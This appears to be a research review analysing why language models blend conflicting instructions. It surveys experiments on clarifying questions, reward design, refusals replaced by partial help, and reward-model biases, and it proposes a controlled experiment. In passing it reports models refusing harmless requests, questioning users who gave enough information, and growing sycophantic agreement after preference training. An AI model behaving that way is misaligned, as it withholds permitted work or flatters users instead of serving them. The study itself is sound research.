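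Raters differ over brevity and detail, and the ten-findings report could divide them in the same way. But the person asking about necklaces hadn't set a word limit, and a stated limit might make raters agree more because it is easy to check. If 90% of them put the limit first, the good blend would need more than eight weaker blends in the pool to beat the 200-word report.

Averaging may also matter less when a single AI rater labels every pair, because there are no opposing groups of raters to average. Its labels may still vary with the wording of a prompt or the order of the replies. If individual raters, human or AI, prefer the blend, the reward model can learn to favour it without averaging opposed preferences.

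Developers could tell these possibilities apart by asking the same raters to rank all five kinds of reply to a request with conflicting instructions, then training a reward model on their choices. If most raters rank the blend second or lower but the reward model scores it highest, averaging is a likely cause. If most raters rank it first, the reward model's high score reflects their preference. Retraining on majority labels, and with the weaker blends removed, would show how much of the blend's advantage depends on how the choices are pooled and which replies are compared.

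## Does training make asking and refusing costly?

Changing the reward can make a model ask much more or much less often. In one experiment, a model trained with a bonus for well-timed questions asked on 87% of ambiguous requests, compared with 17% without the bonus. The evidence that ordinary preference training penalises questions is weaker, because many of the researchers who suspect this haven't measured it. Even if training heavily penalised asking, a model could still follow one instruction instead of blending the two.

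### What a rater sees

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request for the ten-findings report. One is the 450-word blend, and the other asks which instruction should prevail. Only the blend gives the rater a usable draft. The rater can't see the report the model would write after hearing the answer, though it might be exactly what the user wanted.

A careful rater could imagine that later report and credit the question for it, but she would have to guess how well the model would use the answer. If she already finds the draft acceptable, the question may look like a delay.

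Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models rarely ask because raters may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much over a question that leaves the work undone. They describe this explanation as speculation, and their experiment tests a remedy, not whether raters have this preference.

### Labelling a question by what follows

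The remedy is to judge a clarifying question by the answer the model gives after the user replies. The researchers used short factual questions, many of which had several accepted answers, and created one simulated user for each accepted answer. A model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model used that reply to answer the original question again.

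The researchers scored each reply by the share of users who got the answer they expected, either directly or after answering a clarifying question. If one user means American football and another means soccer, a direct answer about one sport scores at most 0.5, while a clarifying question that leads both users to the right answer scores 1. The researchers then turned these scores into preferences between pairs of replies and trained on them with DPO.

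If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won. This rule discourages questions that would make no difference. It also applies when both replies fail every user, so training can favour a wrong answer over a question that leads to another wrong answer.

The table shows results for models that could either ask or answer. The answer score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a model's answers match the full set of accepted answers. The rates of asking are derived from the average number of turns.

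| Base model | Asked before preference training | Asked after | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

Labels that take the next turn into account can therefore make a model ask more often, but they didn't make it much better at recognising ambiguity. The Llama 2 model's decisions to ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same rate of asking. It was better at identifying clear questions that it could answer correctly straight away, with 61.9% accuracy versus 55.4% for random decisions.

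The researchers also trained models that always asked. For one version, they ranked the possible questions by the answers that followed, and for another they ranked them with Starling, a reward model trained on ordinary single-turn preferences. Ranking by later answers gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher, which suggests that Starling was poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. But the researchers only used Starling to compare questions with other questions, so the result doesn't show whether it would score a question below an answer.

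Some of the benefit of asking may have come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the answers they expected, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply could still narrow the possibilities. Even on unambiguous questions, the Llama 2 model that always asked scored 38.3, compared with 25.4 for the version that answered directly.

### Do judges mark questions down?

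The most direct evidence of a penalty comes from *Diverging Preferences*, also led by Zhang. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree about which of two replies is better. In an existing benchmark, they identified cases where the judge marked a model down for asking about an underspecified request or refusing an unsafe one. They consider this unfair because the developer may have deliberately chosen to have the model ask or refuse in such cases.

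These cases come from a benchmark for comparing finished models, not from a training reward. Such a benchmark could still discourage models from asking questions if developers used it to choose which version of a model to release. But the cases were selected because people would disagree about them, so they can't show how judges treat questions in general.

Other papers mainly assert that training neglects asking questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, say that training mostly teaches models to answer and gives little guidance on when to ask. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, similarly criticise training and tests that treat every request as a single exchange. Both descriptions are plausible, but a lack of guidance on asking is different from a penalty for it. A model might seldom ask simply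 because its training data contained few questions.

Researchers could measure the penalty by taking requests that need clarification and comparing the reward model's scores for a good question and a finished answer to each. They would need to do the same with clear requests, where a question should score lower than an answer. The penalty is harmful when the question would have led to a better result.

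### Adding a reward for asking

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) provide the best evidence that the reward affects how often a model asks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables. Some questions omitted a necessary detail, such as the year. The model could ask a simulated user up to three clarifying questions before answering.

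Every version of the training rewarded an accurate final answer. The full method, CIGAsk, added two other rewards. The first added 0.30 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracted 0.30 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly had no effect on this reward. The second, an information reward, measured how much the user's reply increased a separate, fixed model's confidence in the correct answer.

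| Reward used in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, bonus and information | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |
| Final answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| Final answer and information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |

The bonus had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked. The information reward mainly made the questions more useful. Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 70 percentage points.

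The results also suggest that rewarding only the final answer doesn't necessarily suppress clarifying questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked any when tested. After training on the final answer alone, it asked clarifying questions about 8.7% of the ambiguous requests, so that reward was too weak to teach frequent asking.

The full method produced many needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same proportion, roughly three-fifths of the model's questions went to users whose requests were already clear. Its answer score was still the highest of the four because the scoring didn't deduct for the user's time.

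### Penalising early answers

Zhao and colleagues penalised answering too early much more heavily. They built AskBench by taking questions from tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, removing important details, and listing what was missing. A second part adds false claims that the model has to correct. A larger model simulated the user and set the reward for each turn.

| What the model does | Reward |
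|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the final turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2.0 |

The penalty for an early answer applies even if the answer is right, and it is twice the penalty for a wrong answer on the final turn.

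After training with this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model obtained all the missing details before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Its accuracy on these incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Asking better questions probably explains only part of that improvement, because the model's accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 93.6% on a medical test with nothing missing.

The training also made the model question people who had given enough information. On a separate set of tasks, it asked about 94.1% of vague requests, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, down from 100%. A second model, trained to correct false claims, answered only 50% of the clear requests directly. This test was probably very small, since the published rates all fit 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. If so, the two declines in direct answers amount to three and four tasks.

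Some increase in needless questions would still make sense, because the researchers built the training conversations from requests with missing details or false claims, and the model apparently had little practice with requests it should answer at once. They also didn't test other reward values, so we can't tell from their results how much of the change came from the penalty of 2.0.

### When only the final answer counts

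*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers can teach a model to ask. If a request lacks essential information, direct answers fail and earn nothing, while a question can lead to a correct answer. The paper's reward adds credit for brief and helpful questioning, but only when the final answer is correct. When a request is clear, the model earns more by answering without asking.

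For this to work, the model has to ask sometimes during training. Suppose it asks in 1% of its attempts. With five attempts per request, as in CIGAsk, only about 5% of groups contain a question. With 16 attempts, about 15% do. In the other groups, training can only compare direct answers with each other.

An extra reward for asking doesn't solve this problem by itself. CIGAsk deducts 0.30 from each attempt that fails to ask, but when all five attempts in a group fail to ask, they all lose the same amount, so the deduction has no effect within that group. Li and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations that included questions.

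Lucky guesses can also weaken the training signal for asking. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and the model makes five attempts. In four it answers directly, and two of those answers are correct. In the fifth it asks a question and then answers correctly. If only the final answer counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two lucky guesses and the attempt with the question all score 0.4 above the average of 0.6.

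Adding CIGAsk's bonus and deductions changes the rewards to 0.7, 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 1.3. The average is 0.42, so the attempt that included a question is 0.88 above it, while each lucky guess is only 0.28 above it. Even without the bonus, training over many groups should favour asking because it succeeds more often than guessing, but the effect would appear more slowly.

That advantage disappears if the model's early questions are bad. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus, the failure rate of the questions the model did ask roughly doubled. The model sometimes wrote the user's reply itself instead of waiting for one, and sometimes restated the request without asking anything. Neither behaviour gives the model new information, so training on the final answer does not encourage either.

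Conflicting instructions make it harder to train a model to ask. An answer to the financial questions is wrong if it is for the wrong year, but a lenient judge might give the blend in the ten-findings example 0.70. Answering directly would then never score low enough to teach the model that it should have asked.

### Rewarding good questions

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the questions it asked, regardless of whether it completed the task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to help simulated users book things like hotels, restaurants and trains. The model earned one reward for writing its reasoning and a question in the required format, and another for the quality of the question, as scored by an AI judge.

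Task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, while the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A version trained with DPO, on preference pairs that contrasted successful conversations containing a clarifying question with unsuccessful ones without one, reached 45.7% success. The similar results suggest that the training method mattered less than teaching the model to ask useful questions.

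The main results don't include how often the model asked questions, so it is unclear whether it asked more questions or better ones. The reward has no penalty for needless questions, which the researchers acknowledge could encourage a model to ask too many. Training and testing both used booking conversations from the same collection, so results might differ for other kinds of request.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about software bugs. They removed information from bug reports and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask about it before a separate coding agent started work. Rewarding successful repairs would have required running the agent, for up to 30 steps, on every set of questions. They instead rewarded four properties of the questions:

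- The bug report doesn't already answer them.
- They differ from one another and fit the particular bug.
- The user could plausibly answer them.
- They seek the kinds of information that matter most to a repair.

The researchers tested the questions on 250 bug reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
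| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete bug report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about three more bugs than GPT-5, too few to show that its questions led to better repairs. The reduction from 5.1 questions to 3.0 matters more. When the researchers removed the reward for questions that users could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. They suggest that unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with unhelpful material.

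This experiment is mainly about what to ask. CLARITI writes questions for another agent, so it doesn't have to choose between asking a question and giving a finished answer. For one bug, it asked no questions where GPT-5 had produced only unanswerable ones, but the researchers think this was probably a side effect of the quality rules.

A reward can also make a model ask fewer questions and perform better. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to decide when a customer-service agent should ask for clarification. The reward measured how much the question and reply increased the model's confidence in the user's true goal. The reward for not asking was zero, so a question was worthwhile only if it was likely to provide useful information.

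Before training, the small model intervened an average of 4.2 times per task, and the agent succeeded on 14.9% of tasks. After training, the model intervened 1.3 times per task, and the agent's success rate was 17.8%. The rate was 15.4% when no questions were available. The test covered 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gains are only a few tasks.

Deng and colleagues also tried using an AI judge's rating of each question as the reward. This matched their method on the retail tasks, with a success rate of 18.3%. On the airline tasks, which the model hadn't trained on, the success rate was 8.0%, compared with 14.3% without questions. A judge's rating is therefore an unreliable sign that a question will help, especially in an unfamiliar setting.

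### The case for asking less

Asking fewer questions can also produce better results. In tests on household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, which asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about six percentage points better than one that always asked.

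When users could easily correct a finished answer, asking first often had no advantage under the same method. This result would apply less if the assistant were about to send the ten-findings report to someone else.

A capable model can also guess well. On AskBench's incomplete questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the missing details in 12.4% of cases but still answered 56.7% correctly. The much smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained to ask answered 61.5% correctly. For some users, a few extra correct answers wouldn't be worth the additional questions.

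Tests that count only correct answers don't show this trade-off. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for extra turns, found that Llama 4 Scout often succeeded but lost reward because its conversations were long and inefficient. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions increased, repairs stopped improving and a user could answer a smaller share of the questions.

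Some penalties on asking are therefore deliberate. Zhang, Knox and Choi broke ties in favour of direct answers, and Li and colleagues deducted 0.30 for questioning a clear request. AskBench's penalty for still asking on the final turn has a similar purpose. These rules are sensible as long as they don't also discourage useful questions.

### Refusals and partial help

Refusals have a similar disadvantage in training because a bare refusal contains none of the work the user wanted, but not all raters object to them. Among the disputed pairs sampled in *Diverging Preferences*, disagreement over whether to comply or refuse contributed to only about 5% of disputes. In one of the two datasets, disagreement over which of two refusals was better contributed to 20%.

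OpenAI has changed its training to replace some refusals with partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and gives credit for helpfulness. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. A model trained this way can therefore get a higher reward by giving whatever help is safe than by refusing outright.

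OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5 and compared the model with o3, an earlier one trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also more helpful, because it replaced flat refusals with safe alternatives and partial answers that left out details someone could act on. GPT-5 and o3 differ in other ways, but the paper's controlled experiments also favoured the new method.

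This is good evidence that a reward can turn refusals into partial answers. It is weaker evidence about blending, because safety takes priority over helpfulness in this training. The model should stay within the safety rules and then help as much as it can. A partial answer therefore follows the more important instruction and gives up part of the other. The 450-word report, by contrast, breaks both the word limit and the requirement for full explanations.

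### Why a penalty on asking doesn't explain blending

A penalty on questions can make blended answers more common without making the model favour blending over choosing. Suppose a model would ask in 20% of its replies to conflicting instructions, blend in 30% and choose in 50%. If a penalty eliminated the questions but left the ratio of blends to choices unchanged, the model would blend in 37.5% of replies and choose in 62.5%.

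If the model mostly asked about conflicts with an easy middle option, such as the length of a report, penalising questions might mainly produce more blends. The penalty would then increase the number of blends users received, but it wouldn't explain why the model preferred to blend in those cases.

A model that asks about a conflict before doing any work doesn't need to blend or choose until the user replies. A reward for asking could therefore reduce blending whether the original cause was partial credit, averaging or something unrelated to reward. This means that success in teaching a model to ask doesn't show why it used to blend.

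The experiments on asking mostly used requests with missing information, where a model that doesn't ask usually guesses one meaning instead of blending several. However, Li and colleagues give one example of a blended answer. A user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward without saying which year. The model asked only whether the user could provide more context, learned nothing new, and answered 131,028, which combined two years. The correct answer for the year the user meant was 73,260.

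## Separating the three causes from other explanations

A model could blend conflicting instructions even if partial credit, averaging and penalties for asking had no effect. It might misread the instructions as compatible, imitate blended answers in its training examples, write long or vague text because a reward model generally scores such text higher, or respond to wording that suggests a compromise. Each explanation has some support, but no published experiment seems to test them against one another on conflicting instructions.

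### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the conflict | Tell the model that it can't follow both instructions | The model blends less often |
| The model imitates its examples | Test the model before it trains on preferences or rewards | The model already blends often |
| The reward model has a general bias | Score the same replies to a request that contains only one of the instructions | The reward model still prefers the longer or vaguer reply |
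| The wording invites a blend | Remove phrases that ask for a single, combined answer | The model blends less often |

Misreading is unlikely to explain every blend. Lee and colleagues conclude that failure to recognise the conflict doesn't explain their results alone, since models acknowledged it much more often when asked directly. But a model that can identify a conflict when asked may still overlook it while writing, so misreading could explain some blends, including some of the merged answers in *IHEval*.

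*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that don't allow a definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight. Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. A researcher could similarly check a model's reasoning for signs that it detected a conflict before it blended the instructions, although written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

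Wording affects replies to opposed personas, since changing how the personas were introduced altered the form of the reply far more than paraphrasing did. Training may still matter, because it may determine how strongly a model reacts to a phrase such as "this single person". Researchers could test several wordings and check whether changing the reward has the same effect under all of them.

### Reward models that prefer vague answers

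In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For vagueness, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without much detail, then rewrite that vague version to explain the most relevant aspect in more depth, at about the same length. Because both answers were rewrites, the reward model is less likely to be reacting to the rewriting itself.

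The test used 100 questions about research on language processing. Four reward models preferred the vaguer answer about 61% of the time on average. Three of the researchers also judged the pairs of answers, and the reward models disagreed with their majority verdict in more than half of the cases, whereas random choices would disagree in about half. The three researchers had the necessary expertise, but they knew what the study was testing, which may have made them less tolerant of vague answers.

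The reward models also chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while human raters chose it in 33.7%. AI judges such as GPT-4o showed similar problems, and their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these biases to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%. They don't give an equivalent figure for vagueness, but they found that its correlation with raters' choices was about the same in the training data as in the edited pairs. The study therefore doesn't establish that the training data rewarded vague answers.

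After further training on 1,000 pairs that marked a vague reply as the worse one, the reward models preferred vague answers about 30 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Better examples can therefore reduce this bias, whatever caused it.

These biases don't clearly favour the 450-word blend in the ten-findings example. The vague and specific answers had similar lengths, so the closest comparison is between two 200-word reports, one that mentions all ten findings and one that explains a single finding in full. A reward model biased towards vague answers would tend to prefer the first, but both reports follow the word limit. A preference for length would favour the blend over a 200-word report. However, it would favour the 1,500-word report more, and a 1,700-word reply with separate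 versions most.

A simple test could show whether a general bias contributes to blending. Researchers could remove the demand for full explanations, leaving only the 200-word limit, and rescore the same replies with the reward model. The 200-word report should now score much higher than the 450-word one. If the 450-word report still scores higher, the reward model has a bias that doesn't depend on the conflict.

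### Habits in preference data

Preference data can also teach a model habits that its developers didn't intend. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these habits before training. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, to identify features more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same preferences with DPO and measured how its replies changed.

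The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different features changed across the whole dataset, but 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of request. Blending conflicting instructions would be among the less predictable changes, because it occurs only with certain requests. Many of the identified groups of requests made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method could still show whether preferred replies to conflicting requests contain more compromises than rejected ones.

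DPO training on this dataset, called Dolci, also made models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. In one example, the model refused an unsafe request before DPO but followed it more closely afterwards, while adding disclaimers. This fits the idea that preference training can replace refusals with hedged answers, though one example doesn't show how often that happened.

A model can pick up a habit from a small share of its training data. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote example replies to show a chosen trait for 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce such replies. They also created preference pairs favouring that trait for 5% of the prompts in DPO. These changes produced all five traits they tried, including formality, overconfidence and "Conflict Avoidance". The last probably refers to how a model treats the user rather than how it handles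 contradictory instructions. Still, the result makes imitation a plausible explanation for blending, because a model might learn to blend from fairly few examples.

### Comparing stages of training

Researchers could find out when blending appears by giving one model the same conflicting requests after each stage of training. If blends are already common after supervised fine-tuning, imitation is a likely cause. An increase during preference training would fit better with averaging or a reward model's bias, and an increase during rubric training would fit better with partial credit.

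The closest published comparison is in *AbstentionBench*. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model and three versions of Tülu 3, an open model built from it, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The first two stages made the model better at withholding a definite answer for most kinds of unanswerable question. But it became worse when the question lacked necessary details, with a sharp drop after supervised fine-tuning. The final reinforcement learning stage reduced the rate of withholding further.

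The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few questions with missing details. If so, a model can become less likely to ask before any rater or reward penalises a clarifying question. But their definition of withholding an answer includes caveats, partial answers and clarifying questions. It might also include a 450-word report with a note about the word limit, so the results can't separate asking from hedging or blending.

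Supervised fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), base models failed completely on ambiguous questions but were highly accurate after supervised fine-tuning. The results probably differ because the training examples taught the models to do different things.

Other habits change most during preference training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared stages in four open training pipelines and found that in all four, models agreed more with a user's stated opinion after training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest increase came during DPO, when the paper's measure of agreement rose from 19 to 42 points.

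An increase during DPO doesn't prove that raters liked the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. In 125,000 of the training pairs, the "preferred" reply came from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model, with no judge choosing between them. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model. Blending could increase in the same way if the large model blended answers more often than the small one, even without disagreement among raters.

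Researchers could run the missing comparison on existing models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B, including versions from before and after DPO. Six others were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If those six often gave blended answers, neither supervised examples nor preference training could be a necessary cause of blending.

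Even a clear difference between two versions of a model would not identify one cause, because each training stage changes the data as well as the training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of OLMo 2 7B versions. Failures to recall information from the prompt fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 and 48 in the next two stages. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

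Open models may also lack habits that commercial models have. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models use the phrase "rather than" when writing research papers. Raters and open reward models favoured the phrase, yet Tülu 3 8B used it in a minority of papers at every stage and didn't use it more after supervised fine-tuning. Recent GPT and Claude models used it in nearly every paper. *Not X, but When* (2026) found a similar difference for a Mandarin writing habit, which appeared at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters in 12 open models and 2.38 to 8.68 times in commercial ones. So even if OLMo or Tülu models rarely gave blended answers at any stage, training might still lead commercial models to give them.

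### An experiment that varies the three causes

A controlled experiment could train copies of one model on the same conflicting requests and vary only the reward. Each of the three proposed causes would have two settings, giving eight combinations:

- **Scoring:** The same judge gives the same graded marks in both settings. Additive scoring averages the marks for the two instructions. Grouped scoring gives credit only to a reply that fully meets both, so every reply to a conflicting request scores zero.
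- **Raters:** Simulated raters compare the same set of replies. In the uniform setting, they all favour the instruction that comes first in the request. In the split setting, half favour the first instruction and half favour the second.
- **Asking:** A question scores either a fixed amount above the average finished reply to the same request or the same amount below it.

The total reward for a finished reply would be its rubric score plus its score from a reward model trained on the simulated raters' choices. Both scores need fixed scales, and the training should omit GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Otherwise, when grouped scoring gives every reply zero, the division would magnify the reward model's influence, so changing the scoring rule would also change how strongly the raters' preferences affect training.

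The uniform raters must follow a rule that the reward model can learn. If they favoured a randomly chosen instruction in each request, the reward model couldn't predict their choices, and they would look like split raters. Favouring the first instruction avoids this, as long as each type of instruction comes first equally often.

Raters should also see a weaker blend alongside the good one, so that the replies meet the conditions under which the Borda count favours a compromise. If the raters split evenly and each group ranks both blends above the other group's favourite, the good blend gets a Borda count of 0.67 and each favourite gets 0.50. With uniform raters, the reply that follows the first instruction would score highest.

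The comparisons should also include separate versions, so that the reward model doesn't have to extrapolate their value. If both groups ranked the separate versions last, the good blend would still have the highest Borda count, at 0.75 compared with 0.63 for each group's favourite.

Before the experiment, the starting model would need a few examples of each kind of reply, so that all of them appear during training. All eight versions would start from this same model, so the examples couldn't explain differences between them.

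### What each cause predicts

The last three columns of this table show what should happen if each cause has an effect.

| Scoring | Raters | Asking | Partial credit | Averaging | Penalty for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Split | Penalised | More blending | More blending | Fewer questions |
| Additive | Split | Rewarded | More blending | More blending | More questions |
| Additive | Uniform | Penalised | More blending | More choosing | Fewer questions |
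| Additive | Uniform | Rewarded | More blending | More choosing | More questions |
| Grouped | Split | Penalised | No extra blending | More blending | Fewer questions |
| Grouped | Split | Rewarded | No extra blending | More blending | More questions |
| Grouped | Uniform | Penalised | No extra blending | More choosing | Fewer questions |
| Grouped | Uniform | Rewarded | No extra blending | More choosing | More questions |

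Researchers should measure blends both as a share of all replies and as a share of replies that answer instead of asking. A penalty for asking can raise the first share by replacing questions with answers, some of which are blends. If the second share also changed, the penalty would be affecting the balance between blends and choices as well as reducing questions.

The partial-credit explanation is more specific, because additive scoring should encourage blending only when the judge is lenient enough. The experiment could include some conflicts that are marked leniently and others with a strict word limit. If blending increased only under lenient marking, that would be strong evidence for partial credit, whereas an equal increase under both conditions would suggest another cause.

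None of the three causes would make separate versions more common. If they became more common under additive scoring, the judge might be checking for each version without applying the word limit to the whole reply.

The same experiment can test the rival explanations. If all eight versions blend about as often as the starting model, the rewards probably weren't strong enough to matter, and imitation, misreading or the wording of the request becomes a more plausible cause. Compatible requests can reveal a general bias. If one of the trained models also ignores the word limit when it's the only instruction, it has learned to write longer replies whether or not there is a conflict. A version of each test request that states the conflict openly would show how much of the remaining blending comes from misreading.

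### How many prompts and training runs

In Lee and colleagues' tests, 30% of replies were compromises. Suppose one of the causes would raise that rate to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about this many independent prompts in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the chance of detection. Smaller effects need many more prompts. Detecting an increase from 30% to 35%, for example, takes about 1,370 per group.

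To test the scoring rule, researchers would compare the four additive combinations with the four grouped ones, which takes only about 90 prompts per combination, or roughly 710 in total. They can then compare the same replies by type of rater or by the reward for asking, which needs no extra prompts. Testing whether partial credit has a larger effect when raters are split would take about four times as many prompts to detect a difference of the same size.

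Replies to the same prompt can't be counted as independent. If their correlation is 0.5, five replies provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and each group would need about 210 prompts with five replies each. Lee and colleagues' data contain about 14,400 replies to only 160 tasks, so the 30% baseline is less precise than the number of replies suggests.

Labelling errors also increase the number of prompts needed. If a judge correctly labels 80% of blends and mislabels 10% of other replies as blends, a true increase from 30% to 40% would look like an increase from 31% to 38%. Detecting that would take about 720 prompts per group, twice as many as with perfect labels.

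Rewarding a model for asking questions creates another problem, because a model that usually asks leaves few finished answers to study. If it responded to 80% of 350 prompts with a question, only 70 replies would show whether it blends or chooses. Researchers could measure the balance between blends and choices in a second test, in which the user says she can't answer questions.

These calculations cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, which can turn out differently even with the same reward. Suppose the rate of blending varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With one run for each of the eight combinations, the smallest effect the experiment could detect would be ten points, even with unlimited prompts. Three runs of each, or 24 in total, would reduce that to about six points.
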